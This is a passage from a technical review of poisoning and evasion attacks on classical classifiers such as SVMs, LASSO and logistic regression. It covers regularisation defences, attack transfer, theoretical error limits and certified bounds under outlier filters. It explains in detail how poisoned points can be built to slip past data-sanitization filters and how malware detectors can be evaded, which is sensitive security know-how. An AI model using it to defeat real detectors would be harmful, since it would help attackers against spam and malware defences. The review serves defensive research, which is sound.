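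SVMs with an RBF kernel were harder to evade, and again changing C from 1 to 0.1 or 100 made no significant difference. Part of their advantage came from a weakness in the attack. An attacker who follows the gradient of a nonlinear score can end up in a region that contains no files, where the score is flat and still counts as malicious. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the attack towards known harmless files, an attacker with full knowledge evaded one of the RBF detectors much more often. The same term slowed the attack on the linear SVM.

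They also suggest resisting evasion with a different kind of regulariser, which penalises a classifier for labelling empty regions of the feature space as legitimate. An attacker would then have to imitate real legitimate files, which may be impossible if the file must still carry a working exploit. The regulariser may also cause more false alarms.

By comparison, Xiao and colleagues needed 75 poisoned files to bring the error of a similar detector to about 20%. Evasion therefore takes much less effort for someone who only wants to get one malicious file through. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants the detector to fail for everyone.

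### Attacks designed on a different model

Surrogate data can be enough to evade a model as well as to poison it, because attacks often transfer from one model to another. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment, an attacker who trained a surrogate model on only 100 files, labelled by querying the target, evaded the target almost as often as one who knew it exactly.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, by Ambra Demontis and colleagues, explains such results with one calculation that covers both evasion and poisoning. Suppose an evader moves her input a short distance ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and θ the angle between g and the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

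$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta.$$

For poisoning, g is the gradient of the target's loss on clean data with respect to the poisoned point. Its length depends only on the target and measures how vulnerable the target is to a small change. The angle between g and the surrogate's gradient measures how well the surrogate stands in for the target. It also matters how much the surrogate's loss varies from one training sample to another, because an attacker who maximises a highly variable loss may find a point that harms only her own model.

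Demontis and colleagues found that weakly regularised targets had larger gradients and suffered more from both poisoning and evasion. Evasion attacks transferred best from strongly regularised surrogates, whose loss surfaces are smoother. For poisoning, the best surrogate generally had about the same regularisation as the target, because alignment between the two models' gradients mattered more.

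If strongly regularised targets have smaller gradients, a stronger penalty may be a simple defence against poisoning. Its effectiveness may depend on which penalty the defender uses and where the attacker can place her points.

### Sparse and evenly spread weights

Xiao and colleagues argue that LASSO's penalty is the wrong kind for an adversarial setting. Selecting few features makes a model less sensitive to random variation in the training sample but adds some systematic error, or bias. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the disturbances are random. A poisoner, however, adds bias on purpose, and they argue that a method that already has more bias is easier to bias further. The better results for ridge regression are consistent with this argument.

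They cite a 2014 paper by Li and Vorobeychik as finding that LASSO's penalty can also make evasion easier. For example, suppose a malicious file has a score of 3. If a sparse detector gives one keyword a weight of −1, the attacker can bring the score to zero by adding that keyword three times. If another detector spreads the same weight over ten keywords at −0.1 each, the attacker has to add 30 keywords.

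The argument about bias is less well supported for poisoning. Xiao and colleagues did not measure how poisoning changes bias and variance, and they leave that to future work. LASSO's error under attack was only slightly higher than ridge regression's. Xiao and colleagues also tuned λ separately for each method, so the penalties differed in strength as well as form. The better evidence for their view is that LASSO's selected features became unstable sooner.

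### The same poison at different strengths

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) poisoned a linear SVM spam classifier trained on the Enron email collection, at a poisoning ratio of 3%. They designed the poisoned points to get past data sanitization filters, assuming that the defender used a regularisation strength of λ = 0.09. They then kept those points fixed and varied the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9.

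The defender in the main comparison discards points that lie far from the centre of their class. This filter doesn't depend on the trained model, so the same poisoned points get through at every λ, and any change in the error comes from the training. The error generally rose as λ increased. An attack that follows the gradient of the test loss caused an error of at least 18% with matching λ, but less than 10% at λ = 0.009. The paper's min-max attack still caused 22% at that setting.

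Koh and colleagues conclude that their attacks do not exploit overfitting, since stronger regularisation should then have reduced the damage. They argue that error rose with regularisation because a heavily regularised model can't fit both the poisoned and the clean points, and so fits the clean points less well. They suggest that defenders might want less regularisation than they would otherwise use. Some of the rise may not be due to poisoning, because heavy regularisation can also raise the error of a model trained on clean data.

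A small example shows how a stronger penalty can hurt, and also how it can help. Take two features and a linear SVM without an offset. The training set has two examples at (1, 0) with the label +1, two at (−1, 0) with the label −1, and one poisoned point with the label −1. No clean training example uses the second feature, but a new message might contain a little of it. Minimising half the squared weights times λ, plus the average hinge loss, gives these results:

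| Poisoned point | λ | Weights | Clean training examples | New message (1, 0.5), true label +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.02 | (1, −4) | all correct | wrong, score −1 |
| (3, 1) | 0.2 | (1, −1) | all correct | correct, score 0.5 |
| (5, 1) | 0.02 | (1, −6) | all correct | wrong, score −2 |
| (5, 1) | 0.2 | (−0.04, −0.81) | all wrong | wrong, score −0.44 |

With a weak penalty, the SVM fits the poisoned point by putting a large negative weight on the second feature. It still classifies the clean training examples correctly, but it misclassifies any message that uses the second feature even slightly. A strong penalty prevents such a large weight, so the poisoned point continues to shift the weight on the first feature, which the clean examples depend on.

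What happens then depends on how hard it pulls. Once λ is so large that every example violates the margin, the weights are simply

$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_ix_i,$$

where N counts all the training points. A larger λ shrinks these weights but no longer changes their direction. In the example, the four clean points contribute a total of 4 to the first weight, before division by λN. The poisoned point subtracts either 3 or 5. In the first case the clean examples win and strong regularisation repairs the damage. In the second they lose, and strong regularisation makes things much worse.

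Koh and colleagues' result resembles the second case. A filter limits how far each poisoned point can lie from its class centre, but their attacks place many points at the same few locations, so the points' effects on the model combine.

They also tested whether the poison worked under other kinds of training. In one test, the defender stopped after a single pass through the data instead of solving the training problem exactly. In another, the defender used the logistic loss when the attacker had expected the hinge loss. The attacks stayed effective in both tests unless the defender used a filter that removes points with high loss. That filter depends on the trained model, so an attacker who is wrong about the model may fail to get past it.

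### Relearning the penalty as the poison arrives

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the defender keeps λ fixed regardless of how the poison affects her model. A competent engineer would probably notice the falling accuracy and adjust λ. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) argues that research that ignores this adjustment makes regularised models look more fragile than they are. It studies logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss, under a ridge-type penalty. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extends the work to LASSO's penalty and to small neural networks.

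Their defender holds back a small set of trusted examples, $D_{\text{val}}$, and chooses λ to minimise the loss on it. The attacker chooses the poisoned points $D_p$ to maximise some objective A on the examples she wants to affect. Both objectives depend on the weights w, which come from training on the poisoned data:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \mathcal L(D_{\text{val}},w)\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{D_p}\ \mathcal A(D_{\text{target}},w),\qquad w\ \text{solving the training problem with}\ \lambda\ \text{and}\ D_p.$$

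Unlike the earlier bilevel problems, this one is multiobjective, because the outer level has two goals. To model the worst case for overall error, the paper gives the attacker the trusted examples as well and lets her maximise the defender's own loss on them. The two goals then become opposite sides of a single game:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{D_p}\ \mathcal L(D_{\text{val}},w).$$

Taken literally, this order describes a defender who commits to λ before the attacker responds. A defender who retunes after the poison has arrived has the last move and can do at least as well, so the formula, if solved exactly, does not flatter her. The search, however, moves both sides together:

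1. Replace a batch of clean training examples with copies of training examples that have flipped labels.
2. Train the model and work backwards through the training steps, as Muñoz-González and colleagues did, to find how the loss on the trusted examples responds to the poisoned features and to λ.
3. Move the poisoned features to raise that loss, and λ to lower it, keeping both within their allowed ranges.
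4. Return to step 2 until a set number of rounds is complete.

Like the earlier gradient attacks, this search can miss the most harmful poison.

The 2023 experiments used three pairs of classes: the digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers, and aeroplanes and frogs. Each task had 5,000 training images and either 500 or 1,000 trusted ones. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images, or 35% of the total, in batches of 350. For the digits, the attacker optimised all 274,400 pixel values in a batch at once. The reported errors are averages over ten random splits of the data.

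Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four ways of setting the penalty and designed new poison for each. For logistic regression, the error curves followed the same pattern under both penalties:

| Penalty | Error without poison | Error as poisoning increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | low | rises sharply |
| Tuned once on clean data | low | rises sharply |
| Fixed at a very large value | higher, especially for aeroplanes and frogs | rises moderately |
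| Relearned on trusted data | about as low as with no penalty | rises moderately, ending near the curve for the very large value |

The learned penalty grew as the attacker added more poison, then levelled off. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had seen the same growth in 2021 on three similar image tasks. When the penalty was relearned in those tasks, the error stopped rising as the attacker added more points. According to both papers, tuning λ once and then leaving it fixed gives little protection.

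A two-dimensional demonstration shows why a strong penalty worked here. Each class has 16 training points, centred three units either side of zero, and a single poisoned point can lie at most 9.5 units from zero in each direction. The poisoned point rotates the boundary when there is no penalty, but barely moves it when the penalty is strong. The formula for heavy regularisation, which gives the same direction for logistic regression, explains the difference. Under it, the clean points contribute about 96 in total along the useful feature, and the poisoned point can subtract at most 9.5. This is like the (3, 1) case in the small example, but with a much wider safety margin.

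The benefit was larger for neural networks with two hidden layers than for logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the networks' greater flexibility, which gives an attacker more ways to change the decision boundary if the weights are unconstrained.

### Where the findings conflict

The papers disagree less about sparsity than they seem to. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that the ridge and LASSO penalties reduced the error under attack by similar amounts when the defender relearned λ. Xiao and colleagues also found only a small difference in error between their methods. They made a stronger claim about feature selection, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' later experiments partly support. In those experiments, poisoning made the ranking of features less consistent under every setting, and with a very large penalty, ridge kept the ranking more stable than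 LASSO did.

Relearning λ helped less with the feature ranking than with the error. The rankings were usually less stable under the relearned penalty than under the very large one, because the defender chose λ to reduce errors, not to preserve the ranking. Someone who wants to know which genes matter therefore can't assume that protecting accuracy will also protect the list of genes.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also call the results of Xiao and colleagues overly pessimistic, but their evidence is indirect. They tested logistic regression on images and did not repeat the PDF experiment with a relearned λ. In one of their settings, they tuned the penalty once on clean data, which resembles the earlier procedure. However, Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they retuned λ after adding the poison.

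The conflict with Koh and colleagues is harder to explain away. Relearning λ can't account for it, because the very large penalty in the 2023 experiments was fixed too, and it still reduced the damage. The two set-ups differ in other ways:

| | Koh and colleagues | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | SVM, spam emails | logistic regression and neural networks, images |
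| Poison | ratio of 3%, designed for one λ | share of up to 35%, redesigned for each penalty |
| Filter before training | yes | no |
| Trusted examples for choosing λ | none | 500 or 1,000 |

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that the different threat models rule out a direct comparison. They also summarise the 2018 finding as showing that stronger regularisation sometimes makes outlier detectors less effective, which isn't quite right. The distance-based filter removed the same points at every λ, but the model trained on the remaining points got worse as regularisation increased. The loss-based filter could improve, because stronger regularisation raised the loss of some poisoned points it had previously missed enough for it to catch them.

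Any of the differences in the table could explain the opposite results. Without a filter, the attacker can use extreme points that move an unregularised boundary a long way, so a penalty can prevent more damage. A strong penalty also backfires only if her points act on the clean data's main features strongly enough to outweigh them, which may be easier with sparse word counts than with images of trousers. An experiment that varied λ on the Enron emails with and without the filter, redesigning the poison each time, would separate some of these explanations.

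A defender with trusted data can choose the penalty that makes the fewest errors on that data, without knowing which explanation is correct. In the small example, suppose she has three trusted messages, (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) with the label +1, and (−1, 0) with the label −1. If the poisoned point is (3, 1), the classifier misclassifies one of them with λ = 0.02 and none with λ = 0.2, so she picks the stronger penalty. If the poisoned point is (5, 1), the classifier misclassifies one with λ = 0.02 and all three with λ = 0.2, so she picks the weaker penalty.

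Ordinary cross-validation, which tests each model on held-out parts of the training data, is a poor substitute for trusted data because those parts contain poison too. A setting of λ that fits the poisoned points well can look better than it is. Collecting more trusted data does not always help either, at least against an attacker who can see it. When the penalty was relearned, a smaller trusted set gave lower test errors on the digits and clothing, while a larger one gave lower errors on the aeroplanes and frogs. A larger set helps the defender choose λ, but it also helps the attacker find poison that works on new images as well as on the trusted ones.

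The four settings also leave out the obvious alternative of training on the trusted images alone. Five hundred clean images may be enough to tell a 0 from an 8 fairly well. If so, a defender facing a poisoning share of 35% might do better to discard the untrusted data than to regularise against it.

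## Mathematical limits on the damage

To show that some damage is unavoidable, or that no attack can exceed a certain amount, researchers need proofs instead of experiments.

### A limit for every learner

Suppose a learner must find, with high probability, a rule whose error is below e, whatever distribution the inputs follow. Each training example has probability η of being replaced by an attacker, who can choose any input and label. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that no learner can succeed if η is at least e/(1 + e), however many examples it uses and however long it computes.

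*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simpler version of the proof with only two inputs. Input u makes up 97% of the data and input v makes up the other 3%. Candidate rules A and B both label u as +1, but A labels v as +1 and B labels it as −1. In 1,000 clean examples, about 30 are copies of v. The attacker adds 30 wrongly labeled copies of v.

If rule A is true, the training set holds 30 genuine copies of v labelled +1 and 30 poisoned copies labelled −1. If rule B is true, the genuine copies are labelled −1 and the poisoned copies +1. The two training sets are identical, so the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, its error is 3%. Collecting more data doesn't help as long as the attacker's contribution grows in proportion.

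In general, the attacker needs the wrong label on v to appear as often as the right one, so (1 − η)e = η, which gives a poisoning share of η = e/(1 + e). The corresponding poisoning ratio is e, so if the poison equals 3% of the clean data, the unavoidable worst-case error is about 3%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) likewise treats the noise rate as essentially a lower bound on the error any learner can achieve.

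A classifier that labeled v by coin toss would have an expected error of only 1.5% under either rule. Kearns and Li state that their results also cover randomized classifiers, but for this theorem the attacker would then need about twice as much poison. An SVM always assigns the same label to the same input, so the 3% limit applies to it.

An attacker who relabels chosen examples can do twice as much harm per example, because each flip also removes a correct label. If 60 of the 1,000 examples are copies of v, flipping 30 of them leaves 30 copies with each label, so a flip rate of 3% can force an error of 6%. Diochnos analyses a larger case where the correct label depends only on how many of an input's yes/no features are "yes". The attacker picks groups of inputs with a total probability just above e and flips slightly more than half the labels in each group. A learner that minimises its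 training mistakes then gets all of these groups wrong, although only slightly more than e/2 of the labels have changed.

Her power comes from choosing which examples to change. If each label flips at random with probability η, a rule with true error R disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

$$\eta+R(1-2\eta).$$

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of them and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 26%. The perfect rule still disagrees with fewer labels, so a learner that minimises disagreements can find it with enough data. Diochnos shows that such a learner can tolerate rates close to one half even if an attacker chooses which labels to flip, provided that she can choose only among labels selected at random. This helps explain why chosen flips did so much more damage than random ones in the SVM experiments.

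### How close a learner can get to the limit

The limit is informative about SVMs because at least one learner doesn't do much worse. That learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the poisoned training set. If some available rule fits all 1,000 clean examples, that rule makes at most 30 mistakes after the attacker adds 30 points. The rule the learner picks can't make more, so it gets at most 30 clean examples wrong, or 3%. If the best available rule already gets 1% of the clean examples wrong, the same argument gives a limit of 4%. With enough examples, the limits on the error for new data will be close to these figures.

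Kearns and Li prove a more cautious version, in which a learner that nearly minimises its disagreements with a large enough sample reaches an error below e if the poisoning share is below e/4. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, also describes the tolerable share as proportional to e. Learning takes a lot of data when the poisoning share is very close to the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, minimising disagreements can require on the order of $de/\Delta^2$ examples, where Δ is the gap between the poisoning share η and the limit, and d measures how flexible the rules are. A linear classifier on 784 pixels has d = 785, so with e = 10% and a poisoning share one percentage point below the limit, this comes to roughly 785,000 examples.

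With enough data, an increase in error far above the poisoning ratio is therefore a weakness of the learner or its training method. An SVM's weakness is that it minimises the hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes. In the four-point example, after the attacker adds (5, −1), the clean classifier f(x) = x misclassifies only the poisoned point. But that mistake has a hinge loss of 6, and the SVM misclassifies both positive inputs to reduce it. A learner that minimised the number of mistakes would have kept the clean classifier.

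Replacing the SVM with such a learner is hard, because minimizing the number of mistakes is not a convex problem. Kearns and Li studied rules that require several yes/no features to hold at once. They proved that an efficient learner that uses these rules and approaches the best possible tolerance would also give a better approximation algorithm for set cover, a standard hard problem, than the best known. Efficient learners may therefore be unable to keep the damage as low as the limit allows.

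### A certificate for an SVM behind a filter

The limit of Kearns and Li concerns the worst distribution anyone could construct. A defender wants to know how much damage is possible on her own data, with her own learner. Steinhardt and colleagues calculate an approximate upper limit for a defender who first removes outliers and then trains an SVM. Let θ be the model, $D_c$ the n clean points, $D_p$ the εn poisoned points and $\mathcal F$ the feasible set of points that pass the filter. The hinge loss of one point is ℓ, and L is the sum over a set of points. The derivation has four steps:

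1. Replace the average loss on future inputs with the average loss on the clean training data, $\frac1nL(\theta;D_c)$.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned points that pass the filter. The hinge loss is never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. Assume that the defender trains on all the clean data, including any clean outliers that the filter would remove. Training then minimises exactly the total from step 2, so the worst attack produces
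$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal F}\ \min_\theta\ \tfrac1n L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p).$$
4. Swap the maximum and the minimum. Whoever moves second has the advantage, and the swap gives it to the attacker, so the result can't be lower than M. Against a fixed model, she does best by placing all her points at the single feasible location with the highest loss. This gives
$$M\le\min_\theta U(\theta),\qquad U(\theta)=\tfrac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

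Step 2 removes the difficulty of the bilevel problem. In the earlier attacks, the attacker's goal depended on clean data, while the learner fitted clean and poisoned data together. Here the attacker and learner compete over the same quantity, and U is convex in θ even if the feasible set contains only whole-number word counts. Any model θ gives a valid limit on M, so an imperfect search for the best θ only loosens the limit. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a limit on the average loss also limits the error rate.

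In the earlier example with clean inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, suppose the attacker can add one poisoned point (ε = 0.25) and a filter rejects inputs beyond 2 in either direction. The classifier f(x) = x has no loss on the clean data and a loss of 3 on the worst feasible point, (2, −1), so U = 0.75, the lowest value for any linear classifier. If the attacker adds this point, the total loss after retraining is 0.67. Only 0.17 of that comes from clean inputs, and the SVM still classifies all four correctly. The certificate is pessimistic here because it includes the loss on the poisoned point. If the filter allows inputs up to 5, the lowest U is 1.125, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

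### Computing the limit and an attack together

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U with an online learning algorithm, which updates a model after each new example. The algorithm starts from a model with zero weights and runs for εn rounds:

1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model and add it to the attack.
2. Calculate U for the current model, and keep the lowest value so far as the upper limit.
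3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the clean data and the new point, keeping the length of its weight vector below a fixed limit ρ.

For an SVM, the first step is to find the feasible point whose score is most wrong for its label. If the filter is based on distances, this requires solving one quadratic program per class, which standard software can do.

The attack comes close to the upper limit because the algorithm's average regret is low. Regret is the total loss of the models the algorithm used, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best in hindsight. In each round, the algorithm's loss is U for its current model, so its average loss is at least the lowest U. The best single model in hindsight is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the whole attack. The gap between the upper limit and the loss the attack achieves is therefore no larger than the average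 regret, which falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. With 13,007 training images and a poisoning ratio of 30%, there are about 3,900 rounds.

This guarantee applies to the total loss in step 2 of the derivation. Extending it to errors on new data requires assuming that the training set is large enough for training and test loss to be close, and that the clean outliers the filter removes have little effect on the model. The limit on the weights helps with the first assumption by leaving the model less room to overfit. The second is substantial, since Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that remove 30% of the data. The calculation also requires clean data, so a designer can use it to compare defences on known datasets but not to guarantee the performance of a system whose training data may already be poisoned.

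### Results with a filter the attacker cannot influence

The filter in the main experiments combined two tests. The sphere test removes points that lie too far from the centre of their class. The slab test does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an oracle filter, which uses the true centres. Real defenders do not know these centres, but ordinary filters of the same kind are unlikely to stop an attack that succeeds against the oracle.

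The experiments used two image datasets. MNIST 1-7 contains handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish contains 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from a neural network. With 30% poison, no attack tested raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST 1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

The attack that came with the certificate put most of its points near a single location at the edge of the feasible set. It did more damage than flipping labels or following the gradient of the test loss. The gradient method seemed to get stuck at local optima, so earlier gradient attacks may have underestimated the possible damage, at least against this filter.

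These results don't contradict Kearns and Li, whose theorem allows an error of 30% at this poisoning ratio. Their attacker chooses a problem in which the correct labels for 30% of the inputs can't be inferred from the rest of the data. In MNIST 1-7 the two classes are well separated, and the oracle filter keeps the attacker from placing points where they would make the classes harder to tell apart.

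Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews described by 89,527 distinct words. Adding only 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to pass the oracle filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more room without moving the classes further apart.

The 11-percentage-point increase is well above the 3 points in the argument about counting mistakes. However, IMDB has more words than reviews, so a linear classifier could probably fit the training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new reviews. Minimising training mistakes would therefore not necessarily have kept the error to 15%.

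The certificate was also less precise for text. Word counts must be whole numbers, but Steinhardt and colleagues ignored this when they computed the upper limit, which kept the limit valid but made it looser. Their actual attacks had to use whole numbers, so for IMDB they rounded fractional counts at random. The attack's loss stayed far below the upper limit, so a stronger attack on IMDB may exist. Some of the same researchers later improved the min-max attack.

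### Poisoning the filter itself

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. Suppose a class has 100 clean points centred at zero, and the filter rejects any point further than r from the estimated centre. If the attacker adds 30 points at a distance a, the estimated centre moves to 30a/130, which leaves the poisoned points 100a/130 away from it. They pass the filter if a is at most 1.3r. If the attacker puts all of a 30% budget into one of two equally large classes, that class has 60 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, and the poisoned points can be as far out as 1.6r.

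The slab test is easier to subvert, because moving one centre also rotates the line between the two. In the attack on MNIST 1-7, this let the attacker place points far beyond the centre of the opposite class. An attacker facing a fixed filter needs only one location for all her points, but if the filter is estimated, she may want to use some points only to move the centres so that others can pass. Steinhardt and colleagues show that against a two-class SVM she needs at most four locations, two in each class, of which one has a positive hinge loss and the other has zero.

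| Dataset | Class centres | Poisoning ratio | Test error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1-7 | true | 30% | at most 4% |
| MNIST 1-7 | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 40% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 22% |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 23% |

Both image classifiers had an error of about 1% without poison. The 40% error on MNIST 1-7 is above the limit of roughly 31% from the argument about counting mistakes, so this defender did worse than a learner with no filter that could minimise its mistakes. With a poisoning ratio of 5% or less, the calculated limits for both image datasets stayed low even with estimated centres. For MNIST 1-7, the worst training loss was 0.12.

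These limits are less reliable than the ones for the oracle filter. The set of allowed attacks is no longer convex, so theory does not guarantee that the attack comes close to the limit. Steinhardt and colleagues also had to search randomly over how many points to put at each location, which can miss the worst combination.

### When seeing the training data matters

All of these limits allow for an attacker who sees the clean training data. The theorem by Deng and colleagues on LASSO feature selection compares this attacker with a blind one, who knows the algorithm and the exact data distribution but must choose the poison before the training set is drawn. Either attacker succeeds if the selected set of features changes.

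Deng and colleagues show that for any number k of poisoned rows, there is a Gaussian regression problem on which LASSO finds the right features from clean data with high probability, no attacker with k rows who cannot see the data succeeds more than 1% of the time, and an attacker who sees the data succeeds at least 99% of the time. The theorem also holds for any other two probabilities in place of 1% and 99%.

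The proof relies on the unstable features described earlier. An irrelevant feature is unstable if its total product with the residual happens to come close enough to the threshold λ for k rows to close the gap. Suppose λ is 5, the totals of 2,000 irrelevant features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker has two rows that can each move one feature's total by 1.

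- **Without poison**, an irrelevant total exceeds 5 in size in only about 0.1% of training sets, so LASSO almost always selects the right features.
- **An attacker who sees the data** needs one total beyond 3 in either direction. Each feature has a 0.27% chance of this, so at least one of the 2,000 qualifies in more than 99% of training sets.
- **A blind attacker** has to pick a feature and a direction in advance. She succeeds about 0.13% of the time.

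Adding irrelevant features makes it more likely that at least one is unstable, but it doesn't help the blind attacker find it. Deng and colleagues compare the random draw of the training set to a secret key in cryptography. A defender who keeps the data private therefore doesn't also need to hide how the system works.

In Xiao and colleagues' PDF experiment, the attacker needed only surrogate files, partly because the attack only had to raise the loss. The detector also had just 114 features, so fewer could be unstable by chance. With 114 irrelevant features in the example above, only about 27% of training sets would have an unstable one, so seeing the data would help the attacker much less often.

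The two results also differ in what a poisoned point may contain. The theorem depends on a limit on each row as a whole, which forces the attacker to concentrate on a few features. Deng and colleagues' description of the attack limits the sum of the absolute values in a row, but their definitions of instability and resilience limit only the largest value. Under the second limit, the attacker in the example could put a 1 in every irrelevant feature of both rows, raising all 2,000 totals by 2, and succeed about 93% of the time without seeing any data. The PDF detector capped each keyword count separately, so it did not impose the limit on whole rows that the theorem needs.

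## Why some datasets resist poisoning

Steinhardt and colleagues found that film reviews were far easier to poison than images of digits. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, 2023) asked how much of this difference comes from the data itself. They trained linear SVMs and logistic regression models on seven datasets without a filter and attacked them at a poisoning ratio of 3%.

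They used four strong attacks. The influence attack follows the gradient of the test loss, and the min-max attack comes with Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate. The other two, the KKT attack and the model-targeted attack, start from a bad classifier and search for poisoned points that would make training produce it. The table shows the damage from the most effective attack on each dataset.

| Dataset | SVM error without poison | Rise in SVM error (points) | Rise for logistic regression (points) |
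|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST 6-9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Adult (personal records, labelled by income) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| MNIST 4-9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 |

The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, so the choice of attack explains little of the variation.

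A classifier's error before the attack doesn't explain why some datasets resist poisoning either. The SVM on Adult got more than a fifth of its predictions wrong without any poison, but the attacks raised its error by only 3.2 percentage points. To make filtered Enron, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails closest to the clean SVM's boundary. This cut the initial error to 0.2%, but the dataset was still as easy to poison.

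Suya and colleagues call an attack effective if the error rises by more than the poisoning ratio. They class the first three datasets as robust, although the increase on Adult slightly exceeds that threshold. This classification also depends on measuring the rise in percentage points. In relative terms, the error rose tenfold on MNIST 6-9, from 0.3% to 3.0%, but only by about 15% on Adult. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the relative increase may matter more in security applications.

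The figure for Dogfish also calls for caution. The attackers could see the test images, and with only 1,800 training and 600 test images, their poison fitted the test set much too closely. At a ratio of 3%, the error reached 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images. Suya and colleagues therefore took both into account. Pooling all 2,400 images would give an error of about 12.8%, so Dogfish's "moderate" vulnerability depends on how the two errors are combined.

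They also criticise earlier evaluations. Some used very small samples and did not compare the attack with others, as in the 2012 experiments with 100 digits. Others allowed invalid poisoned points or tested too few models and datasets.

### Distance, spread and room for the attacker

Suya and colleagues explain the differences with three quantities, all measured along the weight vector w of the clean classifier:

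- **Separation** is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- **Spread** is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes.
- **Projected size** is the highest value of w · x in the feasible set minus the lowest.

Doubling the weight vector w doubles the separation, spread and size without changing any prediction, so datasets are compared by two ratios, separation to spread and separation to size. A dataset should resist poisoning better when both ratios are high.

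In the four-point example, the clean SVM has the score f(x) = x. The class averages are −1.5 and 1.5, so the separation is 3, and the spread is 0.5. If the feasible set runs from −2 to 2, its size is 4 and the separation-to-size ratio is 0.75. A poisoned point at the edge of this set caused no errors. If the set runs from −5 to 5, its size is 10 and the ratio falls to 0.3. A poisoned point at the edge of this larger set caused two errors.

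When each feature has its own lower and upper limit, the projected size is the sum over all features of the absolute weight times the permitted range. This helps explain why text is vulnerable. For Enron, the limits were the lowest and highest values of each feature in the data, so the attacker could create an email containing every word whose weight has the same sign, each at its highest count. No real email is close to this.

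The next table gives the ratios for the SVMs, first on the test examples that the clean classifier gets right and then on all test examples.

| Dataset | Separation / spread (correct only) | Separation / spread (all) | Separation / size (correct only) | Separation / size (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1-7 | 6.25 | 5.58 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6-9 | 6.92 | 6.70 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 9.65 | 1.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
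| MNIST 4-9 | 4.44 | 3.71 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Dogfish | 5.14 | 4.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 1.18 | 1.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both Enron datasets stand out on every measure. Adult is harder to explain, because its separation-to-spread ratio on all test examples is close to Enron's, which would predict severe damage. Suya and colleagues argue for using only the correctly classified examples, since only those can become new mistakes. That is reasonable, but dropping the misclassified examples makes any two classes look better separated, especially where the initial error is highest. The separation-to-size ratio is more convincing because, even on all the test data, it puts the seven datasets in the same order as their rises in error, apart from ties.

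### An exact answer in one dimension

Suya and colleagues work out the best possible attack exactly for one simple case. The inputs are single numbers, and the two classes are equally common. Both classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation σ, and their means are a distance D apart. The attacker can place points with either label anywhere between −u and u. The learner minimises the hinge loss, but its weight can only be 1 or −1, so it chooses only a direction and an offset.

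The attacker then needs only two kinds of point, (−u, +1) and (u, −1). Every point that violates the margin has an equally strong effect on the offset, wherever it lies. Moving such a point to the edge of the feasible range therefore doesn't change the offset, but it increases the loss and strengthens the push toward reversing the learner's direction. The theorem also assumes that u is large enough for the midpoint between the classes to be at least 1 away from each edge of the range.

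The resulting error depends on whether the attacker can make the weight change sign:

$$\text{error}=\begin{cases}\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right) & \text{if the sign flips,}\\[4pt] \tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\frac{-D+2s}{2\sigma}\right)+\tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\frac{-D-2s}{2\sigma}\right) & \text{if it doesn't.}\end{cases}$$

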